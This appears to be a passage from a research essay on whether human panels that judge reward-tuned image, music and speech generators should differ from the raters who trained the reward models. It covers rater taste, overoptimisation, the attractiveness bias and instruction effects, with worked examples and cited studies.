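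The effective number applies when people appear in the test in the same proportions as in training, as happens when a developer splits one dataset at random. If every contributor instead has an equal vote in the test, the addition is still V/N, where N is the number of contributors. Pick-a-Pic is fairly safe in either case. If its cap of 1,000 interactions had held for everyone, no user could have made more than about 0.17% of the choices, and the effective number would be at least 580.

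Averaging across annotators also works only when they have judged similar things. If one ImageRewardDB annotator had handled most of the watercolour prompts, the reward model would have learned about watercolours mostly from that person, no matter how many others were ranking photographs.

### Where the model breaks down

The formulas make three uncertain assumptions: that taste and quality add together, that all the variables are normally distributed, and that the variances are known.

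Raters in a pool may like more detail until the picture becomes cluttered, but a sum of fixed terms has no such turning point. In the normal model, the KL divergence from the original generator is m²/2, so every gain grows linearly with the square root of the divergence. Gao and colleagues' gold score instead leveled off and then fell as that square root increased. They think this happened mainly because heavy tuning produces outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. The formulas are therefore a better guide to light tuning than to heavy tuning. Gao and colleagues also say the main limitation of their experiment is that it leaves out any mismatch between raters' labels and what people actually want, such as a taste specific to one pool.

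El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether optimising a measure harms the goal depends on how often the two diverge by a very large amount. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which huge discrepancies are fairly common and tend to accompany low values of the goal, so pushing the measure up drives the goal towards its minimum. If the extreme discrepancies come from the reward model's error, the generator finds images that score well but look wrong, and any human panel will object. But if they come from the rater pool's taste, a panel that shares that taste will rate the images highly.

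Nobody has published the variances of taste and quality for an image or audio generator and its training pool. In the model, when taste is independent of quality and the two pools' tastes are unrelated, evaluating with the training pool overstates the gain by a factor of 1 + Var t/Var q. If the variance of taste is a tenth of the variance of quality, the overstatement is 10%, and few developers would pay for a second panel to remove it.

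### Does overlap change which system wins?

Many evaluations are meant to rank systems, so the exact size of a gain matters little. If every system learned from the same raters, a panel from that pool should favour them all, and the ranking should stay the same.

The model largely supports this objection. When taste and quality are independent, rival systems use the same reward model, and the pools' tastes aren't strongly opposed, each panel's gain is m times a positive constant. The constant differs between panels, but every panel ranks the system with the higher m first.

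Evidence from image classification is also encouraging. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes how researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled pictures. Accuracy dropped by 3–15% on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11–14% on the new ImageNet one, but the models' ranking stayed the same. However, the researchers had copied the original collection process as closely as they could. In a human evaluation, that would correspond to hiring new raters from the old pool, so we can infer little from it about what a different pool would do.

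Rankings can be wrong even when the training data are identical. In the example with ornate images, the constant is +0.85 for the same pool's ratings and −0.2 for quality. If one generator is tuned with m at 1 and another with m at 2, the pool's ratings rise by 0.85 and 1.7 while quality falls by 0.2 and 0.4, so the pool ranks the worse generator first.

Comparisons between systems fail more easily when the systems learned from different people. In the first example, suppose generator A is tuned on the panel's own pool with m = 2, and generator B on an unrelated pool with the same variances and m = 2.4. B improves more in common quality, by 1.70 against 1.41. But the panel measures an improvement of 2.12 for A and 1.70 for B, so A wins. B would need an m above 3 to win.

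A related problem affects the evaluation of language models. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) shows that comparisons are distorted when some models have had more training on the kind of task in the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to give every model the same training on the task before the test.

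*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) measured how unequal access to data can affect results on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between chatbots' answers. The researchers trained three copies of one model on data that was 0%, 30% and 70% from the site. On test prompts from the same site, the copies' win rates against a fixed rival were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, the copy with no Arena data scored slightly higher than the other two. A language model judged the answers in place of human voters, and the copies with Arena data had been trained on similar prompts, so the difference in win rates can't all be attributed to raters' taste.

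The closest case in image generation is Xu and colleagues' comparison of three reward models built on different rater pools. They tuned a generator on each model and also used each to pick the best of 64 images. On prompts from real users, ImageReward's picks beat the baseline 73.3% of the time, PickScore's 72.2% and the first HPS's 67.2%. As in the tuning comparison, a slight bias in ImageReward that matched the judges' taste could explain its narrow lead over PickScore, but its six-point lead over HPS would be harder to explain that way.

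## The case for judges from the population served

The training pool's taste may be a valid standard for evaluation if the pool consists of the people who will use the generator. Proponents of separate raters treat that taste as contamination. But suppose the users like glossy pictures and the tuned generator gives them glossier ones. An outsider who finds the results garish hasn't necessarily found a fault, because the generator wasn't made for outsiders.

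The same small model covers this case. Let the goal be common quality plus the taste of the target population, meaning the people whose satisfaction the evaluation should predict. If taste is independent of quality and varies equally in every group, a panel misjudges the gain by

error = m(ρ_panel − ρ_target)Var t/SD(r)

Here ρ_panel is the correlation between the panel's taste and the training pool's, and ρ_target is the correlation between the target population's taste and the training pool's. Overlap inflates the result only if the panel is closer to the training pool than the target population is. With the variances from the first worked example and m = 2:

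| Training raters | Evaluation panel | Gain for the target population | Gain the panel sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| target population | target population | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| target population | unrelated pool | 2.12 | 1.41 |
| unrelated contractors | same contractors' pool | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| unrelated contractors | target population | 1.41 | 1.41 |

A panel from the target population gets the right answer regardless of who labelled the training data. The choice of panel is therefore a question of validity, which is whether a test's results support the claims people make from them. An app's developer needs its users' judgement to claim that they will like a new version, but a researcher needs judges from well beyond the app to claim that a method makes better images in general.

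### MusicRL: trained on users, judged by experienced listeners

*MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) started from MusicLM, a Google model that turns text descriptions into music. The researchers offered MusicLM to the public through a web app. Users typed a prompt or picked a suggested one, received two 20-second clips, and could award a trophy to the better one. The researchers gave no criteria because they wanted users' overall taste. They kept only choices by users who had listened to both clips, which left 300,000 pairs.

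They trained a reward model on 285,000 of the pairs and tested it on the other 15,000, where it predicted 60% of users' choices. Team members also judged 156 pairs and agreed with the users 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about eight points. For comparison, they cite agreement of 73–77% in a dataset of text summaries. Both clips in a pair came from the same model, so many pairs probably differed little in quality, and users chose between them by taste or at random.

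The team then tuned three versions of MusicLM by reinforcement learning. A panel compared each with the original:

| Version | Reward | Win rate over MusicLM |
|---|---|---|
| MusicRL-R | automatic scores for prompt match and acoustic quality | 83% |
| MusicRL-U | the model of users' choices | 74% |
| MusicRL-RU | the automatic scores, then the model of users' choices | 87% |

The raters were fluent in written English and had more than six years' experience listening to varied musical styles. Three of them judged each of 101 prompts, giving 303 ratings per comparison. The win rates leave out ties. MusicRL-R won 65% of its comparisons, tied 22.1% and lost 12.9%, so counting each tie as half a win would lower its win rate from 83% to 76%.

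The researchers reported that tuning on the reward model trained on users' choices led to overoptimisation in under 2,000 steps, whereas the automatic scores took around 10,000 steps to optimise. They ran MusicRL-U for 5,000 steps but kept the version from step 2,000. Overoptimising the user reward sharply reduced the automatic score for prompt match. When they tuned on acoustic quality alone, the user reward began to fall after 10,000 steps. The panel heard only the versions the team had selected, so its ratings don't show how the over-tuned ones sounded to people.

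Using paid raters instead of the app's users reduces the concern about rater overlap, since a taste peculiar to the users can't easily explain a 74% win rate among other listeners. But Cideron and colleagues list this difference between users and raters, which they call a "population gap", as a limitation, and suggest measuring the improvement from the users' perspective. They also describe a motivation gap between users, who have a genuine interest in playing with the generator, and paid raters, who need instructions that can introduce biases of their own.

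The instructions may have affected the result here. The panel had to consider overall appeal as well as prompt match and acoustic quality, the two qualities MusicRL-R was tuned for. The app's users chose the clip with the better prompt-match score only 51.6% of the time and the clip with the better acoustic-quality score 53.3% of the time, little better than chance. The panel rated MusicRL-R and MusicRL-U about equally, but the app's users, who weren't asked, might have preferred MusicRL-U. The preference data are still private, as Herremans and Roy (2025) note in *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences*, so other researchers can't examine whose taste they reflect.

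### What the author of a prompt knows

Kirstain and colleagues make a related argument about images. On a test set of 500 choices by Pick-a-Pic's users, PickScore predicted the user's choice 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human experts drawn from the authors' friends and colleagues and 56.8% for random guessing.

The researchers reason that a prompt only partly describes what its author wants. One Pick-a-Pic user who asked for a "product photo of a sneakers" might have wanted a plain catalogue picture or a dramatic poster, and a stranger has to guess which. Music prompts can be even less specific. Cideron and colleagues point out that "upbeat workout music" could mean a retro guitar solo or a technopop beat.

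But PickScore doesn't have access to the author's intentions either, since its only input is the prompt and the images. Missing context may explain why both PickScore and the experts fell well short of 100%, but not why PickScore did better. PickScore had learned from the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users, probably including some of the people in the test. The researchers had also used separate validation data to set when PickScore's scores counted as a tie, while the experts had no such calibration. And with 500 choices, a lead of 2.5 points could easily be chance.

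Judges recruited from the app's users may share the general taste of the person who wrote the prompt, but they know no more than the experts about what that person had in mind. Only the original writer can judge with that knowledge, or a new user who writes a fresh prompt and judges the results.

Kirstain and colleagues used the judgements of the people who wrote the prompts when they could. To compare automatic metrics, they used 14,000 logged choices on the test prompts to rank 45 variants of image generators. PickScore's ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with the users' ranking. But the images that PickScore selected were new, so the logs contained no choices about them and the researchers needed a separate panel.

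### How well outsiders predict users' choices

Kim and colleagues built Music Arena partly because they consider ordinary listening studies unrealistic. Its visitors write their own prompts and judge the resulting music, so their votes reflect both their taste and what they intended. Later work offers some evidence of how well outsiders can predict those votes.

In a small test reported in *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), two of the paper's authors judged the same 30 pairs from Music Arena without seeing each other's answers or the users' votes. One agreed with the users on 19 pairs and the other on 21, but they agreed with each other on 26. Perhaps the two researchers had similar tastes that differed from the users', or perhaps neither could tell what the people who wrote the prompts wanted. Thirty pairs are too few to measure the gap precisely.

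Larger tests suggest that it is modest. In *MuseCritic*, Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on experts' ratings of complete songs. It predicted 71.4% of users' votes on 733 Music Arena pairs, compared with 67.5% for TuneJury's reward model, which was trained partly on Music Arena votes. In a separate benchmark, Kim, Lee and colleagues found that another model trained on the same kind of expert ratings predicted 73.9% of votes, compared with 71.9% for their own model. Music Arena supplied only about 3% of TuneJury's training pairs, so this isn't a clean comparison of users' and experts' ratings. Still, the models trained on professional musicians' ratings predicted the preferences of the site's visitors well.

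One reason may be that the two tracks in a Music Arena pair come from different systems. If one system is plainly worse, musicians and casual listeners will agree. The difference between these groups should matter more when a developer compares two similar versions of the same generator, as in MusicRL's training pairs.

Missing context may also matter less for music than the ambiguity of prompts suggests. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) regressed Music Arena votes on predicted scores for musicality and prompt match, and found that musicality had by far the larger influence. This fits the weak link between prompt match and users' choices in MusicRL. If people mostly choose the track that sounds better, a listener who didn't write the prompt can judge almost as well as one who did. But both analyses depend on automatic scores, and a poor measure of prompt match would make prompt match look unimportant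 even if users cared about it.

### Fresh judges from the right population

The argument supports recruiting new people from the target population, but not bringing back the training raters, whose individual tastes are already reflected in the reward model. The developer of an app with a million users and 4,000 contributors wants to know what the million users prefer.

The people who volunteer may also differ from those who don't. Kim and colleagues expect Music Arena's visitors to be disproportionately American and enthusiastic about AI. The real users of such a site may therefore not represent the ordinary listeners whose satisfaction a developer wants to predict.

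The argument also doesn't justify drawing the evaluation panel from the same pool as the training raters when those raters were paid contractors. HPD v2's 57 contractors were hired to rate images, and no product was built for them in particular. If more contractors from that pool approve of a generator tuned on the dataset, its actual users still haven't judged it.

The target population isn't always the people who write the prompts. An advertiser may order a picture for shoppers, and a film-maker may order music for an audience that will never read the prompt. These people don't have the prompt writer's context, so a judge who also lacks it may be closer to the population served.

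Developers should also limit how far they defer to users. If the audience is the pool that likes ornate images even with botched hands, its 90% preference for the tuned generator correctly predicts what those users will choose, but it doesn't show that the hands are right. Someone who needs accurate anatomy, say for a medical illustration, would have to check it separately.

### Tests inside a product

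Companies with a live product can have its users judge new outputs. *Playground v2.5* (2024) describes an early example of this for images. The developers ran their studies inside their own image-generation product because they were building the model for its users. Thousands of users took part in each study. At least seven people judged each pair of images, and a model won the pair only if it led by at least two votes.

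Some music evaluations still use expert panels. For the *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026), 50 professional raters with experience of creating or producing music compared tracks without knowing which system had made them. They preferred Qwen-Music to Suno V5, a rival system, 55.4% of the time. This is useful evidence for a tool aimed at producers, but less direct evidence for one aimed at people who want a song for a birthday party.

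Online shops can observe behaviour instead of asking for opinions. In *Evolving Creatives with Clicks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned a model that suggests edits to advertising images for the Chinese retailer JD.com. They published edited images, recorded which edits got more clicks per viewing, and turned the results into 68,704 preference pairs. In a one-week experiment with about 20 million viewings, the tuned model's edits raised the click-through rate by 6.86% relative to the original images.

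Training and evaluation both used shoppers' clicks. The researchers describe the experiment's traffic as feedback both for building preference pairs and for evaluating the model, so some of the same shoppers may have contributed to both. Evaluating the model with different shoppers from the same population would have ruled this out.

The methods ranked differently on image quality than on clicks. Edits suggested by Google's Gemini raised clicks by 5.52%, the second-best result, but came fifth of seven in an average of four automatic rankings of image quality, one of them by PickScore. Three methods that raised clicks by only 0.7–1.3% ranked higher. If the aim was to attract clicks, a panel asked which images were more beautiful might have misranked the methods in the same way.

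*Pinterest Canvas* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separated the training raters from the final judges more clearly. Its system adds backgrounds to product photos or extends the photos vertically. A reward model trained on past annotations by professional raters picks the best of several candidates, and two trained raters then check it for defects. Finally, the researchers showed some Pinterest users the original photos and others the generated versions. New backgrounds raised the click-through rate by 18.0%, and vertical extensions by 12.5%. Since the comparison was with the original photos, these figures don't isolate the effect of the reward model.

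Clicks are also an imperfect measure of satisfaction. When Wang and colleagues counted only clicks that lasted 30 seconds, the gains fell to 7.6% and 6.8%. A shopper who clicks on an attractive picture may also be unable to tell that the generator changed the product's colour or shape. Pinterest relies on two trained raters to check for such changes, and either can mark an image as defective.

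## The case that new raters bring the same biases

Recruiting strangers or users as judges removes a bias only if the new judges don't have it. Some biases are common to most people. Others come from the instructions, and a new panel given the same instructions will have them too.

The small model shows how little a change of panel may achieve. Let s be a shared bias, independent of the other parts, so that the reward is r = q + s + t + e. Every panel now judges by quality, the shared bias and its own taste, and the gain it sees is

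m(Var q + Var s + ρ Var t)/SD(r)

Suppose the variances are 1 for quality, 0.5 for shared bias, 0.1 for taste and 0.4 for error, with m = 2. Quality rises by 1.41, but raters in the training pool report a gain of 2.26 and raters in an unrelated pool report 2.12. Switching pools therefore corrects only a sixth of the overstatement. The two pools nearly agree, and a developer could easily take this as proof that the whole gain is real.

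### A liking for attractive faces

In image generation, the most detailed evidence for such a bias concerns faces. Psychologists have long described an attractiveness halo effect, in which people assume that good-looking people have other virtues, such as intelligence. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether the effect extends to judgments of picture quality.

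The researchers recruited 51 people through Prolific and analysed the answers of 47. Each participant ranked the faces in 20 sets of four, either by "image fidelity/quality" or by "aesthetic preference". The researchers told all participants that the images were AI-generated, but two of the four in each set were real photographs. Participants then rated the faces from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

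The deception let the researchers compare the two photographs in each set. Neither contained a generator's mistakes, so participants ranking them by fidelity had little reason to favour the better-looking person, but they still did. The p-value, which is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if attractiveness had no link with ranking, was 0.0018 for the fidelity wording and 0.0006 for the aesthetic wording. The bias was stronger under the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). Faces that people found trustworthy also ranked higher, though the evidence for this was weaker. Familiarity made no significant difference.

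A simulated leaderboard gives a rough idea of the size of the bias. The researchers matched less attractive photographs (average rating 34.1) against more attractive generated faces (67.9) and fed the participants' choices into 10,000 simulated rankings. The generated faces led by about 124 Elo points, which means winning about 67% of comparisons under the standard Elo formula. When the photographs were more attractive (63.5 against 53.7), they led by only 12 points, but the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller.

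Asking about fidelity helped only a little. In the first match-up, the generated faces led by 117 points under the fidelity wording and 131 under the aesthetic wording, or win rates of 66% and 68%. Mannering and colleagues built these match-ups to show that a leaderboard could be vulnerable, and caution that the results don't measure the distortion in any existing one.

The study is small, covers only faces and recruited all its participants from one platform, so it can't show whether another rater pool would have less of the bias. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, and putting a face first may have led them to rate it as more attractive. The photographs could also have differed in quality, although none was labelled blurred in the source dataset.

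### The same bias in reward models

Mannering and colleagues didn't compare pools of people, but they did test reward models that had learned from different pools. They took 100 face images and used a program to edit 40 attributes one at a time, including age, make-up and attractiveness. They then measured how closely each model's score followed the strength of the edit:

| Reward model | Source of its training choices | Correlation with attractiveness | Rank among 40 attributes |
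|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | contractors, for the HPD series | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | Pick-a-Pic's volunteers | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | a crowdsourcing firm's annotators, plus older datasets | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | raters for a separate preference dataset | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | an annotation company's staff | 0.30 | 4th |

Attractiveness wasn't among the top five attributes for CLIP, the general image-and-text model that developers fine-tuned to make several of these reward models, so the link with attractiveness probably came from the human choices. The link appears in models trained on volunteers' choices and on contractors' choices, and also in Prolific participants, which is what we'd expect if these groups share a bias. The evidence isn't fully independent, though, because HPSv3 also learned from the older datasets.

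Results from edited faces can also be misleading. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened the skin in pictures of faces and found that reward models' apparent preferences on generated faces often shrank or reversed on real photographs. Mannering and colleagues did check HPSv3 on unedited photographs, which they chose because its training data included real images. Its scores correlated at 0.35 with attractiveness labels in each of two datasets. In a regression on one dataset's facial attributes, attractiveness was the strongest predictor of the score.

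### From reward model to generator

Tuning image generators on the reward models passed on the preference for attractiveness. The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a face generator on PickScore. They then rated the results with a separate program trained on people's attractiveness labels for photographs. The ratings trended upwards for both generators over three passes through the training data. The generated faces also became younger and more often female.

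In another experiment they used ReNO, which raises the reward by adjusting the random noise the generator starts from, without changing the generator itself. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the generator PixArt-α initially produced faces with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of optimizing the noise for HPSv2.1, the average was 0.87. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, even though the images now contradicted the prompt.

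This case limits how far a developer can defend the bias as users' taste, because an illustrator who types "unattractive" has not asked for an attractive face. A new panel that only says which face it prefers will probably choose the attractive one again. People who just ask for a portrait may well be happy with an attractive one, and Mannering and colleagues accept that a score should depend on attractiveness when the prompt requests it.

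Once researchers know of a bias, they can try to subtract it from the reward. Mannering and colleagues replace the score S with

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

where A is predicted attractiveness. They choose β₀ and β₁ to minimise the squared change in the score plus a penalty on the mutual information between A and Ŝ, which is zero when knowing one reveals nothing about the other. For each of five generators, they fitted these numbers on 1,000 images and tested the result on another 9,000, using every reward model in the table except ImageReward.

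Before the correction, the correlation between score and attractiveness ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 across the 20 combinations of reward model and generator. Attractiveness therefore explained at most about 12% of the variation in scores on these images, which were generated from prompts describing faces. After the correction, no correlation exceeded 0.11.

The method works only for a bias that someone has identified and can measure, and it inherits any errors in the attractiveness predictor. It also does not correct the same bias in the people who judge the final images.

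### Whether another pool would differ

A panel free of the attractiveness halo effect may be hard to find. Batres and Shiramizu (2023), in *Examining the “attractiveness halo effect” across cultures*, analysed ratings of 120 faces by people in 45 countries. In all 11 world regions, people rated attractive faces as more confident, emotionally stable, intelligent, responsible, sociable and trustworthy. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of the Attractiveness Halo Effect in Men and Women* found mostly consistent halo effects among 554 Brazilian and 326 German observers.

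An experiment with beauty filters suggests that looks themselves cause the effect. In *What is beautiful is still good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) had 2,748 people rate photographs of 462 individuals, with and without a filter. No participant saw the same individual both ways. Participants rated the same individuals as more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy in the filtered photographs.

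These three studies are about judgements of character, so applying them to image quality is an inference. Gulati and colleagues also describe earlier evidence on cultural differences as inconsistent.

Rater pools may differ more in which faces they find attractive. Some preferences are shared. In *Perceived attractiveness of Czech faces across 10 cultures* (Kočnar, Saribay and Kleisner, 2019), raters in ten countries viewed 120 Czech faces and generally preferred those with more average and more feminine shapes. But in *Cross-cultural perception of female facial appearance*, Chinese, Indian, Japanese and French assessors gave French women the highest attractiveness ratings, while South African assessors gave them the lowest.

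A panel from another country could therefore also mistake beauty for quality but disagree with the training pool about which images are beautiful. In the model, s includes the part of beauty on which the two groups agree, and t includes the rest. A new panel would reveal only the effect of t.

### Rules that come with the instructions

Instructions can give raters a common bias even if their tastes differ. Wu and colleagues told HPD v2's annotators to consider both image quality and the match to the prompt. When the two conflicted, annotators were to prefer the image with more appeal and fidelity, or the cleaner image if the other was badly distorted or blurred. They were to decide by the match to the prompt only when the images had similar appeal. In one example, for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", they were to rank a cat with elf ears instead of horns above a blurred image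 with structural faults.

Pick-a-Pic's users chose whichever image they preferred, without a rule to follow. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often selected better-looking images than CLIP did, sometimes ones that followed the prompt less closely.

In the ImageRewardDB guideline, Xu and colleagues stressed alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness. They too usually put fidelity before alignment, but made an exception for images that clearly fit the prompt better and were only slightly worse in other respects. Mannering and colleagues suggest that this dataset's instructions, and having raters score each image before ranking, may explain why ImageReward had the weakest link with attractiveness.

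That is plausible, but ImageReward also learned from different raters and started from a different base model, BLIP. Its guideline didn't exclude beauty either, since it described images deserving the top fidelity mark as error-free and "beautiful and coordinated".

Such rules can greatly change a win rate. Suppose a tuned generator makes the more appealing image in 70 of 100 pairs. Its image fits the prompt better in 10 pairs, the untuned generator's fits better in 30, and the two fit equally well in 60. Judges who always put appeal first, a simplified version of the HPD v2 rule, give the tuned generator a 70% win rate.

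*FOCUS* (2025), a paper on generating several subjects in one image, gave 50 participants nearly the opposite instruction. They had to choose the image that rendered all the prompt's subjects correctly, and go by visual preference only if both did equally well. If visual appeal is unrelated to how well an image matches the prompt, judges following this rule would choose the tuned generator in the 10 pairs where its image matches better and in 42 of the 60 ties, for a win rate of 52%.

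The same people could produce both results, and any panel that faithfully applies the training rule will accept the training raters' trade-off.

Instructions have had a similar effect on datasets for testing language models. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets for which crowdworkers had written questions. On average, about 73% of the sample questions in a dataset's instructions followed the same pattern, such as starting with "What is the name". The workers picked up these patterns, which appeared in 59% of training questions and 62% of test questions. When the researchers left out the samples for two of the datasets, the main pattern became much rarer.

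Parmar and colleagues then trained models on seven of the datasets. On average, smaller models scored about 7% higher on test questions that followed the pattern than on those that didn't, and larger models about 3% higher. Assigning different workers to the training and test questions would probably not have prevented this if both groups had seen the same samples. The results show that instructions can shape training and test data in the same way and make a model look better than it is. The percentages don't predict the effect on an image panel, because writing questions is a different task from choosing between images.

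### Changing the question

A developer can vary the instructions as well as the judges. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected judgements of how well images from four generators matched 2,000 prompts. They used four formats: an overall score, a word-by-word check of the prompt, a list of questions about the image's contents, and a side-by-side choice.

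The rating format could change which generator scored higher. On one of the two prompt sets, Google's Imagen averaged lower than Stable Diffusion 1.5 on overall scores (0.60 against 0.67) but higher on questions about image contents (0.84 against 0.76). Raters also agreed more on the word-by-word checks and the questions about contents than on side-by-side choices. Formats conflicted less often when the researchers kept only the prompts that people judged consistently, so vague prompts caused some of the conflicts.

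Asking about looks and accuracy separately can expose a trade-off, as it did when Kim, Jeong and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1. In *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026), 15 annotators also compared images separately for visual aesthetics and for consistency with the prompt. The researchers hid the method names and randomised the image order.

More specific wording also makes raters more consistent. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) replaced a general question about image quality with one about whether the image looked AI-generated or real, and gave the answers more precise labels. Agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But raters can agree because they share a bias. Mannering and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people tended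 to judge attractive faces as more real, so raters who are asked this question about portraits may still favor attractive faces.

Tasks with a checkable answer depend less on taste. Judges can count the fingers on a hand or the objects in a scene, or mark every distorted area. They can also look at an image and pick its prompt from a list. If judges saw the final PixArt-α faces and had to choose between "an attractive face" and "an unattractive face", most would presumably pick the wrong prompt. That would expose the failure that a preference vote could reward. For speech, listeners can write down the words they hear.

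When Xu and colleagues collected ImageReward's training data, their annotators flagged body problems, such as malformed limbs, in an average of 21% of images across prompt categories. ImageReward was trained on the annotators' rankings, not directly on these flags. A developer who tunes an image generator with ImageReward could have judges flag the same problems in images made before and after tuning, to see whether a higher win rate comes with fewer malformed bodies.

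Checks like these find only the faults someone thought to look for. Counting fingers won't reveal that a generator's faces have all become younger, and an image can match its prompt and still be ugly. A developer who wants to measure overall appeal must therefore still ask people for their preferences.

Applying these findings to the design of a rater panel requires inference, because no known study has shown the same reward-tuned images to the raters who supplied the training data, to new raters, and to judges given a different task.

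## Do reward models learn the tastes of particular raters?

The case for separate raters rests on the premise that a reward model learns the taste of its training pool along with the qualities people generally agree on. If so, the model should predict the preferences of the raters who labeled its training data better than those of other people. New raters from the same pool have different individual tastes but share the pool's taste, so lower accuracy on them shows only that the model has learned individual habits. Researchers need raters from another pool to detect a learned pool-specific taste, but most of the evidence concerns new raters from the same pool.

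### Unseen listeners in the VoiceMOS Challenge

The most direct test of this comes from speech research. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2022* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition in which teams built programs to predict how natural people would find synthetic speech. For the main track, the organisers had eight people rate each English clip from 1 to 5. Teams trained their programs on 4,974 clips and predicted the average ratings of 1,066 others.

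An unseen listener is someone who rated test clips but no training clips. *UTMOS* (Saeki, Xin and colleagues, 2022) reports 288 listeners in the main track's training data and 16 unseen listeners in its test data.

For each team, the organisers compared the squared prediction errors for seen and unseen listeners using a two-sided t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would easily explain. At the usual threshold of p ≤ 0.05, unseen listeners were harder to predict for 16 of the 21 teams and one of three baseline programs, and easier to predict for one team.

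These results are less conclusive than they appear from the count, because every team predicted ratings from the same few newcomers. The organisers mention that listeners were grouped by the set of clips they rated. With eight ratings per clip, the 16 newcomers may have formed only two groups. If one group was unusually harsh, almost every program would do badly on that group's clips, whatever the program had learned about other listeners. The t-test also treats each clip as separate evidence, which would make such a chance difference look more significant than it is.

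The programs also probably couldn't have favoured familiar listeners by much. Teams didn't know who had rated the test clips, so they had to predict one score per clip, whoever was listening. And individual tastes largely cancel out in an average over 288 people.

The competition's other track, called "out-of-domain", used Chinese speech from a separate listening test. Its test set included 76 new listeners, whose ratings weren't significantly harder to predict for any team. But this is only weak evidence that the programs hadn't learned individual listeners' habits. The 285 training listeners had supplied only about six ratings each, too few to learn much about anyone. Between 10 and 17 people rated each clip, so new and familiar listeners probably often rated the same clips, which would make the two groups harder to compare.

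The organisers had met this problem before, in *Generalization Ability of MOS Prediction Networks* (Cooper, Huang and colleagues, 2021). The only dataset in which they tested unseen listeners had a single rating for most clips. Across six prediction models, the average squared error was lower on clips from the ten unseen listeners (0.55–0.76) than on the whole test set (1.07–1.25), so a small group of new listeners can shift the result in either direction.

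### How UTMOS handles individual listeners

Seven of the teams in 2022 trained their models on individual listeners' ratings as well as average ratings. One of them built UTMOS, which researchers later used as a reward for tuning speech generators.

UTMOS combines many smaller predictors. In the main predictors, a pretrained speech model converts the audio into numerical features. Each predictor combines these with a listener embedding, a list of 128 numbers that represents one person, to predict that person's score. If a listener is consistently harsh, the embedding can account for the low scores, so they don't have to lower the predicted quality of the clips. A second embedding identifies the listening test.

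Training also includes an imaginary "mean listener", whose score for each clip is the average of the real listeners' scores. UTMOS uses the mean listener's embedding to score new clips, since their listeners are unknown.

Saeki and colleagues also trained a main predictor without listener identities. On the main track, its squared error for individual clips rose from 0.276 to 0.307, but it ranked the speech systems slightly better. On the out-of-domain track, the error rose from 0.378 to 0.636 and the ranking got worse. They also changed two other training settings, so the missing listener identities may not explain the whole difference.

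This design separates out individual habits but keeps those the training listeners share. A developer who tunes a generator on UTMOS tunes it towards their average taste.

Ren and colleagues' results on men's and women's ratings come from the same main-track data. Their predictor had no information about gender. Its squared error for whole speech systems was 0.141 against men's ratings and 0.194 against women's, even though the average training clip had more female raters (4.25) than male (3.6).

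The predictor may simply rate everything too high, rather than having absorbed men's standards. Men's ratings were only about 0.1 points higher on average, so a predictor that matched them perfectly would have a squared error of about 0.01 against women's. A predictor that overrated everything by 0.2 points relative to men would produce nearly the whole gap. The predictor's scores also correlated almost as well with women's ratings (0.888) as with men's (0.901). If the gap comes mainly from uniformly high scores, it matters little for tuning, which depends on how outputs rank against each other.

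### Later speech and music challenges

*The VoiceMOS Challenge 2023* (Cooper, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes the next year's competition. In one track, 226 people rated the Chinese training clips, which included noisy recordings and versions cleaned up by software, and 110 different people rated the test clips. The best team's ranking of the test conditions had a correlation of 0.95 with the new listeners' ranking, where 1 means identical order.

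A predictor can therefore do very well on raters who weren't in its training data, although the average team reached only 0.63. But this was a favourable case, because the 97 conditions differed in the type and amount of noise, and almost everyone dislikes heavy noise, so individual taste could make little difference.

On the French speech and singing tracks, teams had no ratings from the listening tests they were predicting. The best correlations were between 0.79 and 0.91, and teams that trained with listener information ranked highest. These tracks introduced new voices and new systems along with new listeners, so the results can't isolate the effect of new listeners.

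For music, by contrast, 14 experts supplied all the ratings in *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Each clip received five ratings, and the organisers split the clips at random without separating the experts. Huang (2025), in *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities*, reports that the best team's correlation exceeded 0.95 for both musical quality and prompt match, and attributes this to the test being too easy. Such a score shows only how well a program predicts the ratings of those 14 experts.

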